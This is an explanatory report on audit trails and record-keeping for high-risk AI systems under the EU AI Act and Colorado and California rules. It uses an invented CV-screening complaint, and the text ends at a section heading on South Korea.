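# Audit trails for high-risk AI systems: linking design documents, monitoring and incidents

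## What is a maintained audit trail, and how does it differ from a compliance file?

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events and decisions from which a reviewer can reconstruct what happened, what changed and who authorised it. Laws on artificial intelligence now require such records for high-risk AI systems, which are subject to strict legal duties because of how they are used, for example in hiring, credit, medical devices or policing. The records include design records of how a system was built and tested, operating records of what it does in use, and incident records of serious harm. Different people usually produce them, at different times and for different readers. An organisation may therefore have all three kinds but not keep them connected, leaving no way to trace a harm back to the software version, setting, approval and design assumption behind it.

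Most of the vocabulary comes from the EU AI Act of 2024. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as the organisation that develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as an employer or a hospital. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

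Recruitment software is high-risk under the Act because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates" (quoted in Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, and the duties on Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

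### An invented case

Suppose a software company (the provider) sells a CV-screening system to a large employer (the deployer). The system follows the pipeline that Punzi and colleagues describe. It extracts structured information from each CV and job description, encodes both as lists of numbers, scores how closely they match, and ranks the applicants into a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision.

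The provider tests the system, writes its documentation and releases it in month 0. In month 9 it ships an update. That same month, someone applies to the employer, misses the shortlist and receives a rejection. In month 14 the applicant complains that the system marked them down for a career break taken to care for a child.

The employer knows which applicants it rejected and the provider knows what it changed in month 9, but neither necessarily knows both. A third company may hold part of the answer, because many screening products run on a general-purpose language model that another company trained. Punzi and colleagues explain that, under the Act, a company that builds such a model into a high-risk product is responsible for that product's compliance but depends on the model's developer for much of the technical information it needs.

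### What each kind of record can show alone

The main design record is the technical documentation, in which the provider describes the system's purpose, design, data, tests, risks and monitoring plan. In the CV case, it could show whether the provider tested how career breaks affect scores, and with what results. The provider wrote it before this applicant applied, so it would not contain a record of what happened to them.

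Operating records include logs and monitoring data, which are easily confused. A log is a record of events that the system generates automatically while it runs. A good log might show when the system read this CV, the score it assigned and the CV's rank of 212th. Post-market monitoring is the provider's planned collection and analysis of data on how the system performs after release, to identify any need for correction. The data are mostly totals. They might show that applicants with career breaks were shortlisted less often after month 9, which would be important evidence but would not settle whether the pattern explains this one rejection.

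*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records *about* a system, which cover how people commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it, from records *from* the system, which describe how it actually functioned. Some records therefore concern what should happen and others what does happen. The paper also notes that software can capture events passively, but somebody has to write down the reasons, as programmers do in the short message attached to a code change. Logs will not show the reason for the month-9 update unless somebody recorded it.

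Incident records start from the harm. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The applicant's complaint might fall under the fundamental-rights heading, but somebody has to investigate the allegation to find out whether it meets the definition. The complaint alone records who objects, when, and to what, but contains nothing about versions or settings, because the applicant never saw them.

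The missing information often exists somewhere. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The complaint arrives months after launch, and the bank's reviewers need to know which model version was live, which instructions and settings were active, which customers could see the tool at that stage, who approved the release, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many current deployments, according to the paper, these details are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The paper relies on invented scenarios and does not measure how common the problem is, but the scenarios resemble the CV case closely enough to show what an investigator would have to reassemble.

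### Accountability, and why records are not enough for it

People usually want such records for accountability, a word often used loosely to mean good conduct. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Much of the later work on algorithms has adopted this definition.

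A company that publishes a glossy account of its ethics is not giving account under this definition, because it has no particular forum and has chosen what to disclose. Transparency is not enough either, because information can be open to everyone without any specific body scrutinising it. Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences, though he notes that scholars dispute this. Without that possibility, in his view, the actor is only providing information without commitment. The consequences can be formal, such as fines, disciplinary measures or civil remedies, or informal, such as public embarrassment, and a body other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone still counts as a forum, provided that someone else can act on the findings.

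In the CV case, the actor might be the employer, the provider or each in turn. The forum might be a court, a regulator or, for an internal complaint, a senior manager. Records help the actor inform the forum and help the forum test the actor's explanation. Without them, the forum has to rely on what people remember of a five-month-old decision, and the actor has an incentive to remember it favourably. But an employer could hold a perfect record of every score and still not be held accountable if the applicant has no right to see it and no authority asks for it. Records are necessary for accountability in most such cases, but they do not create the forum, the obligation or the consequences.

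Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, meaning that the actor answers after the fact. It is easy to overlook at release that records therefore have to be useful to someone who reads them later, with a question their writers did not expect.

### The file and the trail

A compliance file is a set of documents assembled to pass a review at one point in time, often a conformity assessment. In that assessment, the provider or an outside body checks before release that the system meets the legal requirements. A maintained audit trail is a record that people and software add to throughout the system's life, and it links design records, monitoring data and incidents to one another. The two differ in four ways.

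| | Compliance file | Maintained audit trail |
|---|---|---|
| When does the writing happen? | Before a review, often from older notes | As each event or decision occurs |
| Who writes it? | Mostly the provider's product and compliance staff | Engineers, approvers, the deployer's staff and the software itself |
| Do entries refer to one another? | Rarely; a reader has to match the documents by hand | Yes, through shared identifiers for versions, datasets, deployments and incidents |
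| What do later events change? | Nothing until the next review | They add entries, and the earlier entries remain |

Maintained audit trails and compliance files are two ends of a range, and most real records fall somewhere between them. Model cards and datasheets, which are standard short descriptions of a model or a dataset, are closer to compliance files. Ojewale and colleagues call them snapshots, typically compiled by hand around a particular release. The tools that engineers use to track training runs are more like audit trails, since they record code versions, data and results as the work proceeds. But they often don't record who approved a change, under what conditions and why, so continuous recording alone isn't enough to make a maintained trail.

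A document's value as evidence depends partly on when it was written. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that documentation is sometimes missing when auditors look for it. The auditors may then write it themselves or require the product team to write it retroactively. This is sensible for a review before launch, but a risk assessment written after the event is weaker evidence in a dispute because it reflects what its writers had learned by then.

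The last row of the table matters most in the CV case. The file from month 0 may be accurate, but a reader who opens it in month 14 will find a description of a version that may no longer have been running when the applicant applied. If the provider overwrites the file in month 9, the description of the original system is lost. Comparing versions also matters legally, because the Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Deciding whether the month-9 update meets that definition requires knowing both what changed and what the provider had foreseen or planned in the original assessment.

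A compliance file is cheaper to produce than an audit trail, and a person can read it from start to finish. A busy system can generate millions of trail entries, which nobody can use without software to search and summarise them. An organisation with a good trail can extract a file from it when a reviewer asks, but building a trail from a file means reconstructing events that nobody recorded when they happened.

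### Where the idea comes from

Records and accountability have long been linked. Bovens, following the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, traces the roots of the modern concept of accountability to the reign of William I. In 1085, William required England's property holders to render a count of their possessions, which royal agents assessed and listed in the Domesday Books. The literal audit trail came later, from bookkeeping. It is a chain of entries that lets an auditor trace a figure in the accounts back to the original receipt or invoice.

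Raji and colleagues recount that when automated accounting arrived in the 1950s, auditors kept using manual procedures and audited "around the computer". In the 1970s, a fraud scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation and the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine the systems themselves. Accounting thus contributed the principle that when a machine does the work, checking the paperwork around it is not enough.

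Aviation contributed the flight recorder, which continuously stores instrument readings and cockpit sound in a casing built to survive a crash. Investigators can therefore use a record that does not depend on the crew's memory or survival. Aerospace engineers also work with traceability, which Raji and colleagues describe as concern with the relationships between a product's requirements, their sources and its design. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes an international software standard that similarly defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between items such as requirements, system elements and tests. Traceability is harder for AI systems because the origins of a large dataset can be difficult to establish and a model's numerical weights do not obviously correspond to written requirements.

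Raji and colleagues brought these traditions to AI development in 2020. They proposed an internal audit in five stages, from scoping to reflection. Each stage produces documents, which together form what they call a "transparency trail". Internal auditors can inspect training data and intermediate models that outsiders usually cannot access. But the audit takes place before launch, so its trail contains much more about how a team built a system than about what the system later did. The auditors are also employees who report mainly to colleagues, so in Bovens's terms the company is its own forum.

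In *Outlining Traceability*, Kroll (2021) examined how AI principles and policy documents from around the world use the term traceability, derived software requirements from them, and found gaps between those requirements and the available tools. In Kroll's account, traceability has to cover both how a system worked and how and why people created it. It connects both to the goals of governance. Even a detailed log falls short if nobody can relate it to a purpose.

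*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) widened the scope of the record by treating an automated decision as an organisational process that runs from the system's conception through its use and consequences to any investigation. The record therefore covers the people around the software, including the deployer. In the CV case, it would include the employer's decision to buy the system and its instructions to recruiters about how far to trust the ranking, as well as the provider's code. Cobbe and colleagues also limit what to keep. As Chappidi and colleagues summarise these limits, records should be relevant to the accountability relationship, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the forum, a test that a large store of raw logs would fail.

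The 2026 proposal by Ojewale and colleagues comes closest to a maintained audit trail as defined here. It puts approvals, waivers and their stated reasons in the same chronological record as technical events, and makes that record tamper-evident, so a reviewer can detect later changes. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that such a trail establishes sequence and structure, and that an entry about an update followed by an entry about a harm does not prove that the update caused the harm. *From Traceability to Justifiability* points out that some standards define traceability broadly enough to include an element's reason for existing, but that the records themselves do not show whether that reason was good. In the CV case, a complete trail could establish that a named manager approved the month-9 update after seeing a particular test result. An investigator would still have to determine whether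 that test was adequate and whether the update had anything to do with the rejection.

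## What does EU law require to be recorded, kept and reported?

The EU AI Act spreads record-keeping over about ten articles instead of imposing a single duty to keep an audit trail. These articles place separate duties on providers and deployers, and only some refer to one another. A provider and a deployer that complied with all of them would together hold much of what an investigator of the CV complaint needs. It is less certain that the investigator could link these records, because the Act requires only some of the links between them.

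The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 but left the articles on risk management, logging, retention, corrective action, deployers and incident reports unchanged. The amendments postponed most of the duties, however, and reduced the paperwork for smaller firms.

### What the provider writes before release

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. It must also evaluate any further risks that post-market monitoring data reveal, which links the system's use back to its design. For example, if the data show in month 10 that outcomes are worsening for applicants with career breaks, the provider must consider that finding in its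 risk assessment.

Under Article 11, the provider draws up the technical documentation before release and keeps it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. For someone tracing a harm, the most useful items are:

- the version of the system and its relation to earlier versions;
- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them;
- what the system is meant to optimise, and how much the different parameters matter;
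- test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed;
- changes that the provider planned in advance, and a description of relevant changes it made later.

In the CV case, a file that met Annex IV should therefore show whether unbroken employment counts towards an applicant's score, and why. It should also describe the month-9 update. But Annex IV requires reasons for design choices and only a description of later changes. A strict reader could argue that an up-to-date file must explain a new design choice as fully as an old one. Even on that reading, the provider need not name the manager who approved the update. The provider can also overwrite the file when updating it, since neither Article 11 nor Annex IV expressly requires it to keep every earlier version.

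The amended Article 11 lets small and medium-sized enterprises, and the "small mid-caps" that have outgrown that category, simplify the Annex IV information they supply. Firms that do so must use a form that the Commission has to produce, and outside assessors must accept it. The European Union set no deadline for the form. All the Annex IV headings still apply, so the form should only reduce how much a firm writes under each one. How much information an investigator loses will depend on how the form treats assumptions and changes, which are easy to shorten. According to the recitals to the amendment, most EU companies are small or medium-sized, so the simplified form could become common.

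Article 17 then requires a quality management system, which is a set of written policies, procedures and instructions. These cover how the provider manages modifications, tests the system, handles data, manages risks, monitors the system after release, reports serious incidents and keeps records. They also include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Article 17 brings design, monitoring and incidents together more fully than any other part of the Act. However, the duty is to have procedures, and a provider could have sound ones for change control, monitoring and incidents that each identify the same software release by a different number.

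The amendment also lets more small firms use a simplified version of the quality management system. Only microenterprises could originally do so, but Article 63 now extends the option to all small and medium-sized enterprises that have no partner or linked companies, though not to small mid-caps. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that one harmonised standard, on quality management, was published that month. The others, including any that would specify the logging duty in more detail, were still under development.

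### What the system and the deployer record in use

A high-risk system must be technically capable of recording events automatically over its lifetime. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 12*, from the Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the logs to capture events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, post-market monitoring by the provider, and the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

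Article 12 therefore explicitly links logs to monitoring, but not to the technical documentation or serious-incident reports. Its stated purposes also do not include working out what happened to one person. An event that matters for monitoring will often matter to an individual too, but a provider could design its logging around overall performance and plausibly claim to have complied, even if nobody could retrieve a particular applicant's score.

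The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a crowd. Their logs must record when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input data led to a match, and which people verified the result. The Act has no equivalent list for CV-screening systems, so the provider has to judge what level of traceability suits the system's purpose and whether that includes the software version, the CV as the system read it, and the score.

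Article 26 requires the deployer, which is the employer in the CV case, to use the system according to the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation and keep the logs under its control. If the employer has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Article 26 does not require the employer to record why a recruiter followed the ranking or departed from it, although that reason could be decisive in determining whether the software or the recruiter rejected the applicant.

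Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the provider must carry out post-market monitoring throughout the system's life to evaluate whether it continues to comply. The data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider "where relevant". Neither phrase gives the provider a clear right to the data it would most want. For example, the provider of a CV-screening system needs to know whom recruiters interviewed and hired. Only the employer has that information, so the provider would be wise to secure it by contract.

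Article 72 also contains the Act's strongest link between documentation and monitoring. The provider bases its monitoring on a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation. A reviewer can see from this documentation what the provider planned to monitor and then ask what it did monitor. If the plan provides for monthly comparisons of shortlisting rates by sex and nobody made the comparison after month 9, the reviewer can see the omission. However, the Act does not require the technical documentation to include the monitoring results, so the provider may keep them elsewhere and in another form.

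The Commission originally had to set a template for these plans in a binding act by 2 February 2026. In the July amendment, the European Union removed that power and instead asked for guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The stated benefit is that each provider has the flexibility to fit the plan to its own organisation. A binding template would have made providers easier to compare and could have required references from plan to log and from log to file, which the guidance may still recommend.

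### What the provider does and reports when something goes wrong

If a provider has reason to consider that its system does not comply with the Act, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately, and to inform deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported the problem, and notify the authorities. A corrective update should then appear in the technical documentation as a change. The Act does not require that entry to identify the complaint, log or monitoring result that prompted the correction, although one reference would be enough to link them.

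Serious incidents bring fixed deadlines. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in the member state where the incident occurred. It must do so as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, from an unofficial online edition of the Act, gives these outer limits:

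| Type of serious incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| General rule | 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, unlawful conduct that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. A CV-screening system that discriminated in the same way for employers across the EU might qualify, and its provider would then have two days to report it.

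After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, the provider must inform the authorities first. The market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of being notified of the incident.

A provider with linked records could meet these deadlines easily, but one without them can still comply because Article 73 allows an incomplete first report followed by a complete one. The article does not list what either report must contain, so it does not require the provider to identify the software version, the log entries or the edition of the technical documentation.

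Who receives the report also varies. Some companies develop both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system that runs on it. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises many of these systems under the amended Article 75, and their providers report serious incidents to it instead of to a national authority. The AI Office then passes the information on. In the CV case, the provider bought its language model from another company, so it would report to the national authority. For medical devices, and for Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, the reporting duty in Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law. A provider would therefore report a misdiagnosis that injured a patient under the medical-device rules, but would report discrimination by the same software under the AI Act.

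### The draft guidance on serious incidents

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance on reporting serious incidents by 2 August 2025. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template that September and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*).

The Act uses the word "malfunctioning" without defining it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* defines a malfunction as any function of the system that does not perform as intended, or a failure to uphold the performance that the provider stated in the technical documentation. This definition links incidents to the technical documentation, which the Act itself does not do. An investigator who wanted to know whether the CV system had malfunctioned would compare its behaviour after month 9 with the accuracy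 figures in that documentation.

Because malfunction is defined partly by the file, the less a provider claims in the file, the less can count as a malfunction. If the file gives one accuracy figure for all applicants, for example, poor performance for people with career breaks may not contradict anything in it. The other half of the definition, which concerns whether the system performs "as intended", reduces this problem, but the file is also the main evidence of what the provider intended. The draft also does not specify which edition of the file counts. If the provider lowered its stated accuracy when it released the month-9 update, the same behaviour could be a malfunction under the old figure and normal under the new one. The sensible choice is the edition that described the version then running, but an investigator would also want the earlier edition, to see that the provider had lowered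 the figure. Article 11 does not clearly require anyone to have kept that earlier edition.

Applying the draft's test of causation requires similar log data. An incident or malfunction causes a harm if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. Indirect causes count. In one of the draft's examples, a recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer pursues only those who pass this first check. In the CV case, an investigator must determine whether the applicant would have made the shortlist if the system had ignored the career break. This requires the CV as the system processed it, the system version that scored it and the scores of the competing applicants, since a rank depends on everyone else in the list. The draft also excludes harm that results from wrong or unexpected use,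 so the investigator needs the employer's settings and instructions as well.

Even a proven case might not be reportable. The European Commission would limit reporting of fundamental-rights breaches to those that significantly interfere with protected rights "on a largescale", such as the exclusion of candidates by ethnicity or gender. One applicant's rejection would probably fall below this threshold unless it was part of a pattern, for instance if the system marked down career breaks generally and most of the people affected were women. Only monitoring data would reveal the pattern, so a provider that did not look for one could treat the complaint as a single case and report nothing.

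The threshold is defensible as a way to spare authorities many reports that call for no action, but there are two reasons to doubt it. First, the Act's definition requires harm to health, property or the environment to be "serious" but, as the draft acknowledges, does not use that word for breaches of fundamental-rights law. Second, the draft's first stated aim is an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. If ten employers each have one complaint about the same software, an authority that receives reports only of large-scale breaches may not learn of any of them. The threshold therefore makes the provider's own record of small complaints more important, and the Act has no express rule on how to keep one.

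The draft goes further than the Act on preserving evidence. Article 73 restricts investigations that alter the system. Under the draft, the European Commission would also look at whether the provider had installed updates, changed settings, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools or modified log files, and whether anyone could still reconstruct the sequence of events. The list does not mention routine deletion of old logs, but this affects the data available to an investigator and would be hard to defend once the provider knew of the incident.

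A deployer, such as an employer, that identified a serious incident would have to tell the provider within 24 hours. If the provider did not answer within another 24 hours, its reporting duties would pass to the deployer, which would probably never have seen the system's technical documentation.

All this remains provisional, as the Commission appears not to have published a final version of the guidance by early December 2026. Several lists in the draft end in an ellipsis where examples are still to come. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists the guidance as a draft in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page that already reflects the July 2026 amendments.

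### The retention gap

The Act sets a much longer minimum retention period for documentation than for logs. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation and the quality-management documents for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, may change the period for logs.

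| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period | Earliest deletion in the CV case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including the monitoring plan | Provider | Ten years from release | Month 120 |
| Quality-management documents | Provider | Ten years from release | Month 120 |
| Log of the applicant's ranking in month 9 | Provider or deployer, depending on who controls it | Six months | Month 15 |
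| Data collected under the monitoring plan | Provider | None specified | Not fixed |
| Serious-incident reports | Provider | None specified | Not fixed |

The complaint in month 14 comes about a month before the log's minimum retention period ends. If the employer spends six weeks on an internal review before contacting the provider, and nobody suspends routine deletion, the provider will have a complete technical file but no log of the ranking. The file can outlast the log by 105 months, nearly nine years. An applicant who waited until month 16 to complain might find the log already gone.

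Logs from before the update disappear sooner. By month 14, a provider that deletes entries after six months has none from before month 8. It can compare the updated system with only about one month of the old version's behaviour, and a month later with none. Totals from the monitoring data might fill the gap, if the provider kept them. The Act requires the provider to keep the monitoring plan for ten years, but Article 18 does not mention the monitoring data, so the provider decides how long to keep them.

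Logs must be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A lawyer for a rejected job applicant would argue that a recruitment system's logs must therefore be kept at least until the applicant's time to bring a claim runs out. That seems right, but the organisation that holds the logs first decides what period is suitable, and the logs may no longer exist by the time a court or regulator disagrees.

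For the systems that the AI Office supervises, the amending regulation gives it five years from an infringement to impose a fine, ten times the minimum period for keeping logs. The AI Office can order a company to retain data, but this does not help if the company has already deleted the entries. The minimum is short because these logs are full of personal data, which data protection law discourages keeping without need. That reason does not apply to a software version number or the date of an approval, so the Act could have set a longer period for those parts of a log.

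### When the duties start

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amended Article 113 sets new dates for Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules in Article 6 and all the duties described above from Article 9 to Article 26. These sections apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, such as CV screening, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product rules in Annex I, such as those for medical devices.

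The amendment does not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Articles 72 and 73 on monitoring and incident reports. Under the general date in Article 113, these articles have applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, records them as in force from that day for AI in products under Section A of Annex I. If that is right, the duties start in the wrong order, because providers of those products would have to analyse performance and report serious incidents two years before they had to build systems capable of logging. For Annex III systems, the gap would be 16 months.

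Latvijas Banka reads the dates differently, giving 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the start of incident reporting as well. Slides from the Council of the European Union on the 2025 proposal give the reasoning for this reading, which is that no system legally counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. Duties elsewhere in the Act for providers of high-risk systems may formally apply before then, but they have no practical effect because nobody is yet subject to them. The slides predate the final text and use a different article as their example, but the final text has the same structure, since it defers all of Article 6 except a paragraph about guidelines.

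The Council's reading is more convincing, and Article 111's rule for older systems supports it. Systems already on the market when the postponed sections take effect are exempt from the whole Act, except its outright prohibitions, until their design changes significantly. A CV-screening system released in autumn 2026 would therefore be exempt from Article 73 under this rule too. On the literal reading, the duty would be in force but apply to hardly anyone. A cautious provider might still start monitoring and reporting early, but the date to plan for is the one on which the logging duty also begins.

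The duties for AI in regulated products may still change. By 2 August 2027 the Commission has to specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, and it can then limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. Those articles cover documentation, logging and retention, but not monitoring or incident reports. The European Union also changed the Act so that it no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028, including those on quality management, log retention, monitoring and incident reports.

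### Older systems and the need to prove that nothing changed

Applying Article 111 depends on a record of design changes, which many providers lack. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly on or after that date. The exemption covers a type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the date can keep selling identical ones. If the design changes significantly, the full set of duties applies, including a conformity assessment.

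The timing of the CV provider's update could therefore decide whether the Act applies. If month 0 is January 2027, the update falls in October 2027, before the cut-off, and the system remains exempt however large the update was. When the complaint arrives in March 2028, the Act does not require the provider to have a technical file, logs or a monitoring plan. If month 0 is June 2027, the update falls in March 2028, after the cut-off, and the provider needed all three before releasing it, but only if the update counts as significant.

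To tell whether an update is a significant change, the provider needs dated versions, a description of what changed, and test results from before and after the update. But the Act does not require exempt providers to keep change records, so the firms that rely on the exemption may find it hardest to check whether it still applies. A regulator who suspected that a series of small updates had added up to a significant change would face the same difficulty, with less access to the code.

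The test for a significant design change is also hard to apply to older systems. Recital 177 of the Act treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, which depends partly on what the provider foresaw in its original conformity assessment. Older systems never went through that assessment under the Act, so there is no agreed baseline for measuring the change. A provider that intends to rely on Article 111 would be wise to create one by storing a dated copy of the system and its documentation before 2 December 2027. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities are exempt only temporarily and must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

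## What records do other countries and regulated industries require?

The EU AI Act requires few links between the records it demands. Other regimes can also be judged by whether they only require organisations to keep records for some years or also require design records, operating records and outcomes to refer to one another. Most general AI rules outside the EU require little more than keeping records. Medical-device and securities rules, most of which predate the AI Act, require stronger links.

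### Colorado: a version number for the applicant

Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 that would have linked outcomes to design, but it never took effect. It would have required deployers to write impact assessments. It would also have required a developer (Colorado's word for the provider) to tell the attorney general and its other known customers within 90 days of learning from a credible report that its system had discriminated. *Senate Bill 26-189* replaced the act in 2026 with a narrower law that contains neither duty and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

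The new act covers technology that "materially influences" decisions in areas such as employment, lending, housing and insurance. This includes ranking or scoring people if it affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor, so the act would cover the CV-screening system even though a recruiter makes the decision.

The act creates a path from a decision to a design record. The developer must notify each deployer of any update that it should know is likely to materially affect the system's outputs or performance, including changes to model parameters and default settings. It must also keep version identifiers, changelogs and those notices for at least three years. When a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the system's role and offer a simple way to request further details, including the version number "if applicable". In the CV case, the applicant could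 learn which version ranked them, and an investigator could look up that version in the developer's changelog and find the month-9 update.

Under the act, the developer's records "include" version identifiers and changelogs, but the deployer's records only "may include" them. An employer would probably need to keep the version number anyway to show that it could answer applicants' requests, but the act does not clearly require this. The changelog also need not explain why a change was made or who approved it.

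The retention periods also start at different times. The deployer's three years run from the decision, and the developer's from the creation of each record. If the CV system rejects someone in month 35, the employer must keep its records until month 71, but the developer may delete the original description of the system, written in month 0, after month 36, when a dispute could still arise.

The act doesn't require the deployer to report complaints or outcomes to the developer, or the developer to revise its documentation in response. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so applicants can't sue under it, but they keep their rights under discrimination law.

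The start date is somewhat uncertain. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended after xAI sued over the earlier act, and that the attorney general would hold a hearing on 26 October about the implementing rules. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the date the duties begin.

### California: four years of data, and every version of the risk assessment

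Two California agencies have each issued rules that affect hiring software. The employment rules have applied since 1 October 2025, according to Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*. They require employers to keep personnel records for at least four years, up from two, starting from the date the record was made or the date of the personnel action, whichever is later. The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) confirms the four-year minimum.

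The records now explicitly include selection criteria and "automated-decision system data". The Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) defines these data as whatever goes into or comes out of the system, including employment outcomes, and any data used to develop or customise the system for a particular employer. In the CV case, the employer would have to keep the CV and the score until month 57, compared with month 15 under the EU AI Act's minimum.

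The longer period prevents early deletion, but the investigator still has to match the records. The employer can comply while keeping the score, the selection criteria and the customisation data in separate places with no common identifier. The rules also apply to the provider only indirectly. Waddell and colleagues note that the final version dropped a proposed retention duty for companies that sell or provide such systems. A provider that screens applicants on the employer's behalf may count as the employer's agent, and therefore as an employer, but one that only licenses software probably doesn't. In that case, the month-9 changelog could fall outside the rules.

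The rules on bias testing give employers a reason to keep more records than the retention duty requires. The Civil Rights Council text makes anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case, including how recent and how good the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded. This is milder than the account by Waddell and colleagues, who list testing among the requirements. An employer that can show a test result, a decision and a resulting change in settings has a better defence than one that has only test reports. The rules therefore encourage employers to link outcomes to design, but don't require it.

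The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA, or CalPrivacy) has separate rules for larger businesses. Their duties on automated decision-making start on 1 January 2027, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). These duties apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (Francis and Gluck, 2025) explains that a human counts as involved only if they can interpret the output, actually review it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Whether the CV system is in scope therefore depends on how the recruiter uses the shortlist, and it is in scope if the recruiter accepts every ranking without reading it. The business would need a record of the recruiter's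 behaviour to prove it either way.

Zweifel-Keegan notes that where the rules apply, people can ask how the technology processed their information, what output it produced about them and how the business used that output. Colorado offers them less information about individual decisions.

Businesses whose data processing poses a significant privacy risk must also write a risk assessment before the processing begins. According to Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026), they must review it at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change that creates new harms, makes known ones worse or more likely, or weakens a safeguard. The business must keep all versions. According to Alston & Bird (2026), this duty lasts until the processing ends or five years after the assessment is completed, whichever is later, and the agency can demand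 the full report on 30 days' notice.

Keeping every version goes further than the EU AI Act requires. However, a complaint does not trigger the 45-day update to the assessment, because it is not a change in the processing. Suppose the month-9 update harmed applicants with career breaks and nobody noticed until month 14. The employer should have revised its assessment soon after month 9, but it could have done so only if the provider had told it enough to recognise the risk. If nobody connects the complaint to the month-9 update, the complaint need not affect the assessment until the next three-year review.

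These rules may change again. On 4 December 2026 CalPrivacy (2026) opened a formal comment period on amendments. The CPPA's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) for November lists sections on automated decisions among those to amend, but not section 7155, which sets when businesses must update risk assessments and how long they must keep them.

### South Korea and two sets of government rules

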